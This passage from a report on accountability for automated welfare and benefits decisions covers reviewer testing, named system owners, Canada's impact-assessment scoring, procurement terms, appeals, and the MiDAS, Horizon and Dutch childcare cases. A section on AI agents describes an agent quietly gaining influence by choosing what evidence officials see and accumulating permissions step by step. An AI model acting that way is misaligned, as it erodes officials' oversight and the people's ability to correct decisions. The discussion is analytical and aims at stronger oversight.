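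Elish's idea does not excuse every reviewer. An officer should answer for ignoring the hospital letter if she had it on her screen, the power to act on it and 15 minutes to read the file. If her managers gave her only two minutes, they should be held responsible.

### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An agency can check whether a reviewer has enough time for full reviews, without examining any of her decisions, by dividing her working time by her caseload. If she has 200 cases to check in a 450-minute working day, she has 2.25 minutes for each. If opening the file, reading the letter and comparing it with the rule takes at least six minutes, she cannot be doing a full review of most cases.

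The agency can then test reviewers by planting errors. Staff take old cases with known answers, introduce mistakes the software might make, such as leaving out an exception or counting holiday pay twice, and put the cases unmarked in the reviewers' normal queue. The agency must block the planted cases from taking effect. Airports have long tested security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

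Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, they will miss 300 out of 500. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 test cases. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 28% to 54%, which means reviewers would miss between roughly 230 and 360 errors. Even if they missed only 230, the agency could not rely on review as its main protection.

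The test is more useful if the agency repeats it and gives reviewers more time per case. Suppose the 500 errors are spread over 10,000 cases, and reviewers with six minutes a case catch 40 of the 50 planted errors. At that rate, 100 real errors would pass instead of 300. The extra 3.75 minutes per case would take 625 hours in total, or about three hours for each additional error caught. That may be too much for a bus pass renewal, but it is a small amount of time to spend catching an error that would stop someone's income.

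Planted errors are a limited test because the people who design them can include only the faults they have thought of. Obvious errors will make reviewers look better than they are, and too many will make them unusually alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for hidden objects and found that they missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An agency should therefore spread its test cases thinly over several weeks. It should also tell staff about the tests, and use the results to change workloads and screens before using them to judge individuals.

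Override rates are easier to collect but much easier to misread. A rate near zero may mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Even a rate that looks reasonable can hide poor review, as in this invented comparison of two offices with 10,000 cases each.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 500 | 400 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 200 | 380 |
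| Correct results that reviewers spoil | 190 | 10 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Errors after review | 490 | 30 |

Each office overrides 390 results. Review removes nearly all the errors in Office B but almost none in Office A, where reviewers introduce nearly as many errors as they fix. A test that uses only planted errors would miss the ones reviewers introduce. To detect those, the agency also has to include cases where the software is right, or have a second official re-examine a sample of the overrides without knowing who made them.

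Recorded reasons help the agency distinguish the two offices. If Office B's officials mostly cite a document or fact that the program lacked, while Office A's mostly write phrases such as "not appropriate in the circumstances", the agency has reason to examine Office A first. Recorded reasons can also mislead, because an official may invent one afterwards or choose the first item on a drop-down list to save time. The agency should also compare override rates between officials and between groups of claimants. Differences between officials are easier to interpret if the agency assigns cases at random, since otherwise an official with many overrides may have harder files.

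Australia's health department planned to monitor overrides in the IAT so that it could bring assessors back into line with its guidance. It could also have used those records to find out where the algorithm fails. If assessors had been free to change a result and record why, repeated entries about motor neurone disease might have alerted the department to the problem well before June.

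## Naming who answers for a system before it is used

Records of overrides can improve an algorithm only if somebody has both the job of reading them and the power to change the algorithm. In a large agency, that job and that power often belong to different people. Assessors see the cases that go wrong, a policy team controls the rule and a supplier controls the code, so each can reasonably expect one of the others to act.

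### The problem of many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected holding the person in charge responsible for everything, because she would take the blame for things she could not have known while her subordinates escaped it. He also rejected holding the organisation responsible as a whole, because nobody in particular would have to explain anything. He preferred to ask what each official contributed, and whether she knew or should have known what would result.

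That question is hard to answer afterwards if each contribution was small. Suppose the woman in the income-support example loses her payment because she was in hospital on the day of her interview. Five parties contributed to that decision, and each has a fairly good defence. A policy officer wrote the instruction on absences and assumed that staff would deal with exceptions. A programmer followed the instruction, which did not mention hospitals. The supplier of the appointment software reported every blank entry as a missed interview, as its contract specified. A manager allowed two minutes a file, and a case officer approved the suspension.

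A system that combines a statistical model with a written rule creates another gap in accountability. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a payment that goes through because its fraud score is 0.72 and the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the model may have scored it too low, or somebody may have set the threshold too high for that type of payment. When data scientists own the model and another team owns the threshold, each team can blame the other.

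Canada's federal pay system, Phoenix, had the same trouble, though it was ordinary software. After its launch in 2016, it paid tens of thousands of civil servants too much, too little or nothing at all. The Auditor General reported in 2018 that the executives in charge had removed important functions to stay within budget, cancelled a pilot and launched Phoenix without testing it as a whole. The department's most senior official had no independent source to tell her that it wasn't ready. Phoenix failed even though it had people in charge, so an agency also needs somebody outside the project to check what those people report.

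### Who must know, sign and stop

An agency can prevent much of this by dividing the duties before launch. The system owner is the named senior official responsible for a system's design, use and withdrawal. She ranks between the minister or agency head, who decides the system's purpose, and the case officers who use it.

| | Must know | Signs | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister or agency head | What the system can do to people, under which law, and how badly it could fail | The choice to let it advise, decide or enforce, and the owner's appointment | The whole scheme |
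| System owner | How the code interprets the law, what the tests found and what the supplier plans to change | The launch and every significant change | The system, or any one of its functions, on the same day |
| Case officer | The facts of the case, the rule and the tool's known gaps | The individual decision and the reason for it | A penalty in the case before her |

The middle role is the easiest for agencies to leave vague. A committee can advise the owner, but members of parliament need one person to question about the system as a whole. That person has to be senior enough to refuse a launch date and close enough to the work to understand a test report.

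The system's owner should sign specific statements, because "I approve this system" gives a later inquiry very little to examine. She could instead certify that lawyers have checked the code for section 12 against the statute, that 300 test cases produced four errors, and that staff can halt suspensions within an hour. If the owner of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework had been required to write down where in the process an officer considers whether to cancel a payment, she would have found that there was no such step.

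An owner's power to stop a system also has to work in practice. When Australia's employment department paused cancellations, it had to block them by hand, and some went through anyway. An owner should rehearse stopping the system before launch.

Programmers and suppliers answer to the owner through their employment or contract. A programmer who doubts an interpretation of the law should be able to record the doubt and get a written answer, because she may be the first to notice that the instruction doesn't mention hospitals.

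A named owner can become a scapegoat, like Elish's human operators, if she lacks a budget or the minister ignores her advice. In British government, the senior official who answers to parliament for a department's money can refuse to proceed with spending she considers improper or poor value unless the minister gives her a written direction. The government normally publishes these directions. A similar rule for software would leave the owner responsible for her advice and the minister responsible for overruling it. Senior officials change jobs often, so each new owner should sign for the system when she takes over, and the previous owner should still answer for what she approved.

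### How Canada scores a system

Canada has one of the most detailed procedures for deciding who must approve what. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which serves the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. The Directive gives most duties to the Assistant Deputy Minister who runs the program using the system, or to another person the head of the department names. The government amended it on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

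The Directive covers decision support as well as automated decisions. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a program that only gives an officer a score or a summary is covered even if the officer makes the final decision. A department cannot avoid the Directive by adding a human decision-maker, as it might under laws that cover only fully automated decisions.

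The Directive applies to about 97 institutions, but the tax agency is exempt under its own statute. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them. The Directive also excludes programs that only calculate or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. That exclusion is sensible for an age limit, but officials might have described Robodebt as a calculation. Robodebt is better read as replacing an officer's judgement about whether a debt existed, so the Directive would cover a Canadian equivalent.

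Before launch, the department has to complete a questionnaire and publish the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk points. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level.

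Suppose a department is designing a program that flags missed interviews, uses past cases to estimate whether the claimant had a good excuse, and advises an officer whether to suspend payment. The six areas and maximum scores below come from Canada, but the points for this invented system are assumptions.

| Area | Features of the invented system | Maximum | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Many claimants are disabled or in other disadvantaged groups | 22 | 13 |
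| System | An outside company built it | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Staff can read the model, which doesn't learn during use | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | It concerns a social benefit | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | People may lose their income and then their home | 52 | 30 |
| Data | It uses personal information from several agencies | 55 | 31 |
| Total | | 169 | 91 |

At the design stage the department has only 50 mitigation points, so it makes no deduction:

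91 / 169 ≈ 54%, which is Level III

The department must complete the questionnaire again before launch. By then it has consulted claimants' groups, finished a privacy assessment and built an audit trail, which bring its mitigation score to 64:

0.85 × 91 / 169 ≈ 46%, which is Level II

The drop matters because the requirements depend on the level. The next table follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments, so the final wording may differ. The 2023 text has the same rule on who makes the final decision. However, it let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts, and it required no notice at Level I and no special approval at Levels I and II.

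| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effect on people | Little or none, and brief | Moderate and short-term | High and hard to reverse | Very high and irreversible |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | Plain notice that software makes or assists the decision | The same | The same, with directions to an explanation of how the system works | As at Level III |
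| Human involvement | The system may decide alone, but people check its quality and can override it | The same | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval | Assistant Deputy Minister | Assistant Deputy Minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At Level III, an officer had to make every decision in the invented system. At Level II, the department could let the program suspend payments by itself, although a wrongful suspension would hurt the claimant just as much. Any project with a raw score from about 87 to 99 can fall from Level III to Level II in this way. It would be safer to let good mitigation reduce the paperwork but never remove the human decision. A defender of the rule could reply that consultation and audit trails reduce risk, and that the Directive only sets a minimum, but a privacy assessment does nothing for a woman whose payment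 stops while she is in hospital.

Not knowing an answer can also lower a department's score, because the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. This is fair for mitigation questions, where the department earns no credit, but for risk questions it makes a department that hasn't looked for a problem appear safer than one that looked and found it. If the invented department left risks worth seven points unexamined, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50%, and it would reach Level II without any deduction.

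Published scores may not be directly comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance system give it 27 points and Level II. The results for another, which uses machine learning to help manage the workload, give it 30 points but Level I, with no expert review required. Levels depend on the percentage of the maximum score, so the two results can only be consistent if they come from versions of the questionnaire with different maximums.

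The 2024 draft also required departments to record complaints and overrides and use them to correct the system. Before launch, they had to send the Secretariat a summary explaining how the system is fair and effective. The draft dropped the Directive's section on penalties for non-compliance, though the government's general compliance rules may still apply. Departments can ask an internal government board for exceptions.

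There is little evidence that the Directive improves decisions. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on it told Canadian members of parliament that departments kept asking what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one. The published assessments record what departments planned to do. Measuring the effect would require error rates from before and after an assessment, or from similar systems with and without one.

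### Duties in Europe, the United States and Australia

The four governments differ most in whether anyone outside the agency checks the assessment.

| | Does it bind? | Who checks? | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive | Yes, for the departments it covers | Mostly the department, with outside experts from Level II and central approval at Level IV | Published assessments, but little on outcomes |
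| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | From 2 December 2027 for benefits systems | National market surveillance authorities | None yet |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies, with waivers | The agency and the White House budget office | Lists of systems, but little on outcomes |
| Australia's planned framework | Not yet | Undecided | None |

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an agency that uses a high-risk system, such as one that assesses benefit claims, to assign competent people to oversee it. The agency must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. A public body may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register.

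Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most such systems. The agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs. The agency sends the results to the national authority but doesn't need its approval. The EU process therefore gives an outside body an assessment to examine, while Canada sets firmer conditions for launching a system.

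Neither article applies to these systems yet. The deal that moved the date also set August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. It also restored suppliers' duty to register AI systems. Under the original Act, public authorities had until August 2030 to make many older systems comply, so some existing benefit tools may not have to comply until later.

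The White House budget office's April 2025 memo M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. Someone who did not build the system must review the impact assessment. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

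The phrase "principal basis" is more open to dispute than Canada's test, because an agency can claim that a score was only one factor among several. The budget office can also replace the memorandum whenever an administration changes policy, as it did with the 2024 version. Individuals have little chance of enforcing the memorandum in court.

iTnews reported that Australia announced its framework in July 2026 as one of five AI safety priorities. Until the Attorney-General's work on the framework produces a law, agencies rely on existing administrative law and the Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy. That policy requires named owners and impact assessments for some uses, but it covers only AI, so it probably wouldn't apply to simple arithmetic like Robodebt's. The new framework would be more useful if it covered every automated decision, whether or not it used AI.

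### Keeping control when buying a system

An owner cannot answer for software that her supplier won't let her examine. Santoro treats purchasing as a form of government because a public body uses the contract to hand part of its authority to the people who design the system. He would make suppliers demonstrate the required limits, such as what the system may optimise and when it must pause, before they win the contract. Cohen and colleagues say that suppliers who configure and update an agency's tools can partly control what its officials see. They also note that the trade secrets exception in American freedom of information law protects technical details of tools that agencies buy. They propose an Office of Government Integrity to oversee the government's technical systems and expose their misuse.

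The contract should first give the agency access to the code and the records. The British Post Office, a publicly owned company, used accounts kept by Horizon, a Fujitsu system, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data, and the Post Office had to pay extra if it made more than a set number of requests for it each year. Investigators therefore had a reason to do without the records that could have shown whether the software was at fault. A benefits agency should hold its own copy of the logs so that it can check a claimant's story at no extra charge.

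The agency also needs the right to test the system and to let outsiders test it. Canada's Directive reserves this right for audits, investigations and court cases, and extends it to every released version of the software. Older versions matter because a claimant who appeals in May needs to know what the program did in March. The 2023 text required the supplier to deliver each version to the department.

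A supplier of a large language model rarely hands over the model itself, and may change or retire it while the agency is using it. The agency can still record the version, instructions, input and output for every case. It can also require the supplier to keep the old version running until the agency has tested the new one on its own cases. Two weeks' notice of a change is too short if those tests take six weeks. M-25-22, the American memorandum on buying AI that accompanied M-25-21, tells agencies to require notice before a supplier adds new AI features, and to include terms that make it easier to change suppliers.

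Finally, the agency needs a way to run the service without the supplier. It should own its data in a format that other software can read, and have a written copy of every rule the system applies. It also needs a simple fallback. For a monthly benefit, it could repeat last month's payments while staff handle new claims by hand. Some people would receive the wrong amount, but very few would receive nothing. The 2023 text of the Canadian Directive required continuity plans for systems at the higher levels. The 2024 draft removed that requirement, perhaps because other government policies cover it.

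All this costs money, and a town council has little bargaining power against a global software company. A central government can help by writing standard terms and negotiating for many agencies at once. If no supplier will accept the terms for using its software to stop people's payments, the agency should not buy software for that purpose, though it may still be acceptable to buy it for transcribing meetings.

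### Agents that act across agencies

These arrangements depend on somebody being able to identify the system and the decision. Both are harder to identify with AI agents, which are usually language models that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

Suppose a claimant reports that her partner has moved in. An agent finds the partner in the population register, obtains his income from the tax office, changes the household record, recalculates her benefit, informs the housing office and drafts a letter. An officer then sees the letter and clicks "approve". If each of the six steps is correct 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the share of files with at least one error is:

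1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

An officer who checks only the letter will miss the errors in the first five steps, which affect nearly 10% of files. If the agent picked another man with the same name, the letter may match that man's income. Rejecting the letter also comes too late to prevent the first consequences, because the housing office already has the wrong information and may have raised the tenant's rent. The tax office can say that it only answered a request, and the housing office can say that it relied on an official notice.

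Solozobov sorts these problems into scattered decisions, fragmented evidence and unclear responsibility. He lists six kinds of record an investigator would need, such as the logic behind a decision and any human override. A system of written rules produces five of them almost automatically, but in his analysis a system of agents provides none in full. Solozobov is an independent researcher who reasoned from his own framework and did not test it on a working system. A careful agency could record much more than his analysis suggests, especially if it built every agent itself. His point is stronger when an agent calls another company's service, because that company may keep the logs itself or keep none.

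*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares the official who gives final approval with a Chinese emperor. In the Tang dynasty, the court's messengers gradually gained authority to prioritise some reports and delay others, so they helped decide which problems the emperor dealt with. An AI agent that selects the documents and drafts the decision can gain similar influence while the official keeps the right to sign. Niu suggests logging which evidence the software showed the official, which it left out, and which options the official could choose.

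Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that more capable and digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in their AI sectors. He thinks such governments may absorb failures internally before the public notices them. The same pattern would appear if capable governments made fewer mistakes, so the comparison only weakly supports his theory. The historical parallel explains the risk well but does not show how often it occurs.

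Some tasks are still suitable for agents. *Is government ready for AI that acts, not just advises?*, from SAS, which sells such software, argues for delegating tasks that are bounded, auditable and reversible. Ensley Tan, who leads SAS's public-sector consulting in Asia-Pacific, recommends agents for "process friction, not public authority", such as moving information between systems or reformatting documents. He would be much more cautious about benefits, licences and enforcement. His caution carries some weight because SAS would presumably gain from a broader recommendation. Tan also warns that people soon learn to click through confirmations that appear too often, so asking an officer to approve all six steps would not solve the problem either.

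In September 2025, Ukraine's government put an agent into public use for a task of roughly this kind. Diia.AI, an assistant on the government's public services website, can issue a certificate of income through a chat. The task is narrow, the person concerned requests the certificate, and the government can replace a faulty one. But an error is not completely reversible, because a bank may refuse a loan based on the wrong figure before anyone notices.

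An AI assistant's role in Canada's pay administration could expand over time. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) designed an assistant to help reduce its backlog of pay cases. It reached Level II on an older questionnaire in PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*. Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes a Compensation Virtual Assistant, which the government says helps handle cases more efficiently and consistently. If an assistant gathers documents and drafts a calculation, a pay adviser can still check the result. If a department later let it change salaries and recover overpayments, the system would have a different function, even if the model stayed the same. Canada's guide requires a new assessment when a department upgrades how a system functions, but an agent can gain powers through a series of small permissions, each of which may look like maintenance.

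The owner should approve a list of what the agent may read, change and send, and treat every addition to the list as a significant change. When the agent uses another agency's systems, the owner of those systems should approve the actions they will accept from it. A shared case number in every log would let either owner reconstruct the full sequence of actions.

Officers should approve an agent's work at the points where it begins to affect somebody, which may be well before the work is finished. In the example, the agent can find the partner's record, obtain his income and prepare the calculation on its own. An officer should confirm that the agent has found the right man before it changes the household record or contacts the housing office.

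## Appeals, outside scrutiny and repair after errors

If the officer confirms the wrong man, a stranger's income will reduce the claimant's benefit. She may be the only person able to notice the error, and she then has to convince someone who can correct it. Most countries let her complain to several bodies, which differ in what they can examine and how many people's cases they can correct.

### From the letter to the correction

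Suppose the woman who missed her interview because she was in hospital receives a letter stopping her income support. The details vary by country, but she usually starts with an internal review, in which another official at the agency looks at her file again. If that fails, she can go to a tribunal, which hears her in person and can normally replace the decision with its own. After that, she can go to court, often only on points of law. She can also complain to an ombudsman at little or no cost. An audit office and the legislature will rarely look at her case, but they may examine the system that led to the decision.

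| Body | What it can see | What it can order | Whose cases it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Her file, often through the same software | A new decision | Hers |
| Tribunal | Her file and any evidence she brings | A new decision | Hers |
| Court | Whether the decision or the rule was lawful | Cancellation of either, and sometimes damages | Hers, or everybody's if it strikes down the rule |
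| Ombudsman | The agency's records, and complaints from many people | Usually nothing, but it can recommend a remedy | Any group, if the agency agrees |
| Audit office | Samples of files, costs and controls | Usually nothing, but it reports to the legislature | Nobody's directly |
| Legislature | Documents and witnesses it can summon | New law and money for compensation | Everybody's |

Someone challenging a decision can get quick help only from bodies that review one case at a time. Most of the bodies that can detect a pattern across cases have no power to change her decision. A tribunal that hears five similar cases in a month may suspect a fault in the program, but it often cannot make the agency look for more.

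The first steps also depend on her receiving the letter, being able to answer it, and having her answer read by someone who is free to consider it. Paper-based offices usually provided all three, but automated systems in Michigan and South Africa failed on these points.

### Fraud findings that people never saw

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it often spread earnings evenly over a period, in this case three months.

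When the figures did not match, MiDAS put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many claimants had stopped checking their accounts once they found work. If a claimant did not reply, the program recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from the claimant's wages and tax refunds. By the time claimants noticed, the 30-day appeal period had often passed.

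In 2015 the agency stopped letting the program decide on fraud by itself. It later reviewed the findings and reversed 93% of the first 22,427 cases. A wider review put the error rate at 85% for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% for another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. A reversal means that the agency could not support the accusation of fraud, so some of these people may still have been overpaid. Staff involvement may not explain the lower error rate, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

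Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages when the state violated their due process rights under the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October, so no court assessed the damages. About 3,000 people were due to share the money, roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The two error rates imply about 44,000 wrongful findings, so the settlement covered about 7% of them. A short deadline for suing had excluded people whose money the state took earlier. Many others got refunds but no compensation for the bankruptcies and lost homes that some blamed on the accusation.

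### An appeal that repeats the same check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who cannot support themselves. It pays R370 a month, less than half the food poverty line, and about 8 million people receive it. The social security agency, SASSA, assesses applicants by computer. It searches government databases for signs of other income and asks each applicant's bank how much money came in that month. If the total exceeds R624, the agency refuses the grant. For example, an applicant with no income would fail this check if her sister sent her R700 for a school uniform.

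She could appeal only online, and the regulations barred new evidence, so she could not send a note from her sister. The National Treasury told the High Court in Pretoria that appeals were meant to reduce wrongful refusals, though it accepted that the rules might need widening.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research institute, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations, and the court ruled in their favour on 23 January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) found that the bank check counted every deposit as income, whatever its purpose. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them long after leaving a job or course. Twala held that income means money a person regularly receives from work or investments. He declared both checks invalid, along with the ban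 on new evidence and the rule that people could apply only online. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income threshold. The government had asked for about two years to fix the problems, and he gave it four months to produce its plans.

Twala agreed that a scheme of this size carries a huge risk of abuse, but he concluded that the government was using the checks to hold down spending. He was less clear about what should replace them. The claimants had suggested, as an alternative, that SASSA be ordered to ignore the bank results until it corrected the faults. Twala instead struck down the bank check, which left the agency with little beyond applicants' own answers about their money. The government estimated that defining income more narrowly would raise the cost to as much as R60 billion a year. That estimate may be too high, as Twala thought, but a court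 that removes a control on this scale should probably say more about what would be acceptable.

It is also hard to tell how many people the software wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations came in. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital process. But the same regulations cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, which would have reduced approvals even if the checks had made no errors. Mark Gaffley, who wrote the explainer, works for an organisation that has joined the case as a friend of the court (an outside adviser) and argues that such systems need stronger safeguards.

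Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the claimants put the databases' error rate at 33% and the share of appeals that fail at 99%. The appeal failure rate cannot confirm the error rate, because an appeal that repeats the same check on the same data will reject nearly everybody, whether or not the original refusals were right. For the same reason, a low rate of successful appeals does not prove that an agency's decisions are accurate.

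The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. An appeal normally suspends an order like Twala's, so by the hearing applicants had waited 19 months for it to take effect. Even among approved applicants, 10% to 15% were not getting their grant each month at the time of the High Court case.

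### Why most errors survive appeals

Even a fair appeal corrects only the cases that people bring. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 adverse decisions and 1,000 of them are wrong. If 10% of the people affected appeal and half of those win, the appeals correct 5% of the errors:

1,000 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.50) = 950 errors remain

If the agency doubles the number of appeals by making them easier, 900 of the 1,000 errors remain. The agency's own records will also understate its error rate, as with Australia's aged care reviews. Before the change, they show 50 reversals in 10,000 decisions, or 0.5%, when the true error rate is 10%.

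The British Post Office cases show the same problem with criminal convictions. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that involved accounts from the faulty Horizon software. By early 2024, years after the High Court had exposed the faults, the appeal courts had overturned only about 100 of these convictions. Parliament then passed an act that quashed hundreds more in a single day in May 2024. Ministers accepted that this might clear a few guilty people, and some lawyers disliked Parliament overturning court verdicts. But some people had already died waiting, and the rest would otherwise have had to appeal one by one.

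#### Auditing closed cases

An agency can estimate its real error rate by re-examining a random sample of closed cases, including those that nobody appealed. In the example, a sample of 300 adverse decisions would contain about 30 errors, and the agency could be fairly confident that the true rate lay between 7% and 14%. At three hours a case, the review would take 900 hours. The auditors need information from outside the file, because the decision will seem correct if the hospital letter is missing. They should phone the claimant and ask what happened.

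The United States does something like this for food assistance. Every state regularly checks random samples of households that receive it and of households it has refused or cut off, and federal reviewers re-check some of the results. But a state can lose money for a high rate of wrong payments and not for a high rate of wrongful refusals. This gives states a stronger financial reason to prevent overpayments than to find people they have wrongly turned away.

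An audit can also reveal errors with a shared cause. If 12 of the 30 errors involve hospital stays that the program could not record, the same fault probably affects about 400 of the 10,000 decisions. Appeals will already have corrected about 20 of these. If the agency finds and reopens the other 380, the remaining errors fall from 950 to 570, a reduction that extra appeals could not realistically have achieved.

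#### A duty to reopen

Agencies often resist reopening old cases, because a decision normally becomes final when the deadline for appeal passes. Section 44 of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code requires an authority that wrongly refused a social benefit to correct the decision even after it has become final, and to pay arrears for up to four years (one year for some basic benefits).

In Britain, by contrast, when a court or tribunal finds that the benefits department has misread the law, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 generally stops other claimants from recovering arrears for the time before that ruling. The rule protects the budget from large unexpected bills. It also means that the department can save money by misreading the law if several years pass before anyone wins a case.

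The German rule seems better for automated systems. Finality mainly protects people who have relied on a decision, and nobody except the treasury relies on a wrongful refusal. Capping arrears limits the cost. The duty would be stronger if the agency had to search for other affected cases as soon as it learned of a fault, without waiting for each person to ask.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

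The Dutch childcare benefit affair lasted more than a decade, although parents had access to every body in the table above. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and settles the amount afterwards. It demanded large sums from parents it suspected of fraud, many of whom had a migration background. Three separate things failed, although people often describe the affair as an algorithm that went wrong.

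The first was a risk model that the authority used from 2013 to choose applications for checking. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that it treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model unlawfully used whether an applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who checked the applications with the highest scores were not told what had raised them. The model did not select everyone affected. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency.

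The second failure was the recovery rule. Suppose a mother received €12,000 in a year and owed her childminder a contribution of €1,500, but could prove she had paid only €1,300 of it. The tax authority would reclaim the whole €12,000 rather than a share proportionate to the missing €200. Officials also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in instalments.

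The third failure came when parents went to court. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that the law did not allow the tax authority to claim back less than the full amount. It held this view until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could and should consider proportionality, although the statute had not changed. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

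| | What it did | If this alone had been put right |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Chose some of the parents to check, partly by nationality | Other parents would have received the same ruinous demands |
| Recovery rule | Turned a small shortfall into a debt for the whole year | Biased checks would still have happened, but mostly led to small bills |
| Courts' deference | Upheld the rule in case after case | Parents who appealed would have won years earlier |

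The recovery rule probably caused most of the harm, and it would have done so even in an office without computers. The model was also at fault, because it discriminated in selecting who was exposed to the rule, but a better model would not have prevented the affair.

Outside scrutiny came early but had little effect. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but they received none until after the scandal became public. Members of parliament and journalists kept asking for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021.

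#### The state of compensation in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the Dutch government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to its online statement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). Each recognised parent gets back what the tax authority wrongly collected and receives at least €30,000 in total. By February 2026 the government had assessed all the recognised parents, and some 7,400 had objected to the result.

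Parents who had lost more, such as a home or a job, could claim further damages. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and 3,300 had received payment, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). About 9,000 were waiting for a commission that assesses each person's actual losses. At its existing speed the commission would have needed another 15 years, so the government asked these parents to switch to one of two routes that pay standard amounts.

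The faster route is an online portal, through which parents can get an offer within a month. Four out of five parents prefer the other route, a foundation where they first tell their story to a person. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that the foundation was settling about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and needed to settle 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. Settling 675 a month for 15 months implies roughly 10,000 outstanding cases, which would take until the middle of 2029 at 300 a month.

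The budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Recognised parents have received an average of just over €40,000 each after their assessments, about €1.7 billion in total. The rest includes further damages, debts, payments to children and former partners, help from local councils and a great deal of administration. In October the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for the councils' help (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

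No form of compensation has satisfied everyone. Joop's opinion article *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* objects that standard amounts treat a parent who lived with the problem for two years the same as one who lived with it for sixteen. An individual calculation is fairer in principle, but it takes much longer and may produce a lower sum. The flat €30,000 payment avoided most disputes about proof. It probably also attracted applicants with little or no loss, which lengthened the queue for those who had lost most.

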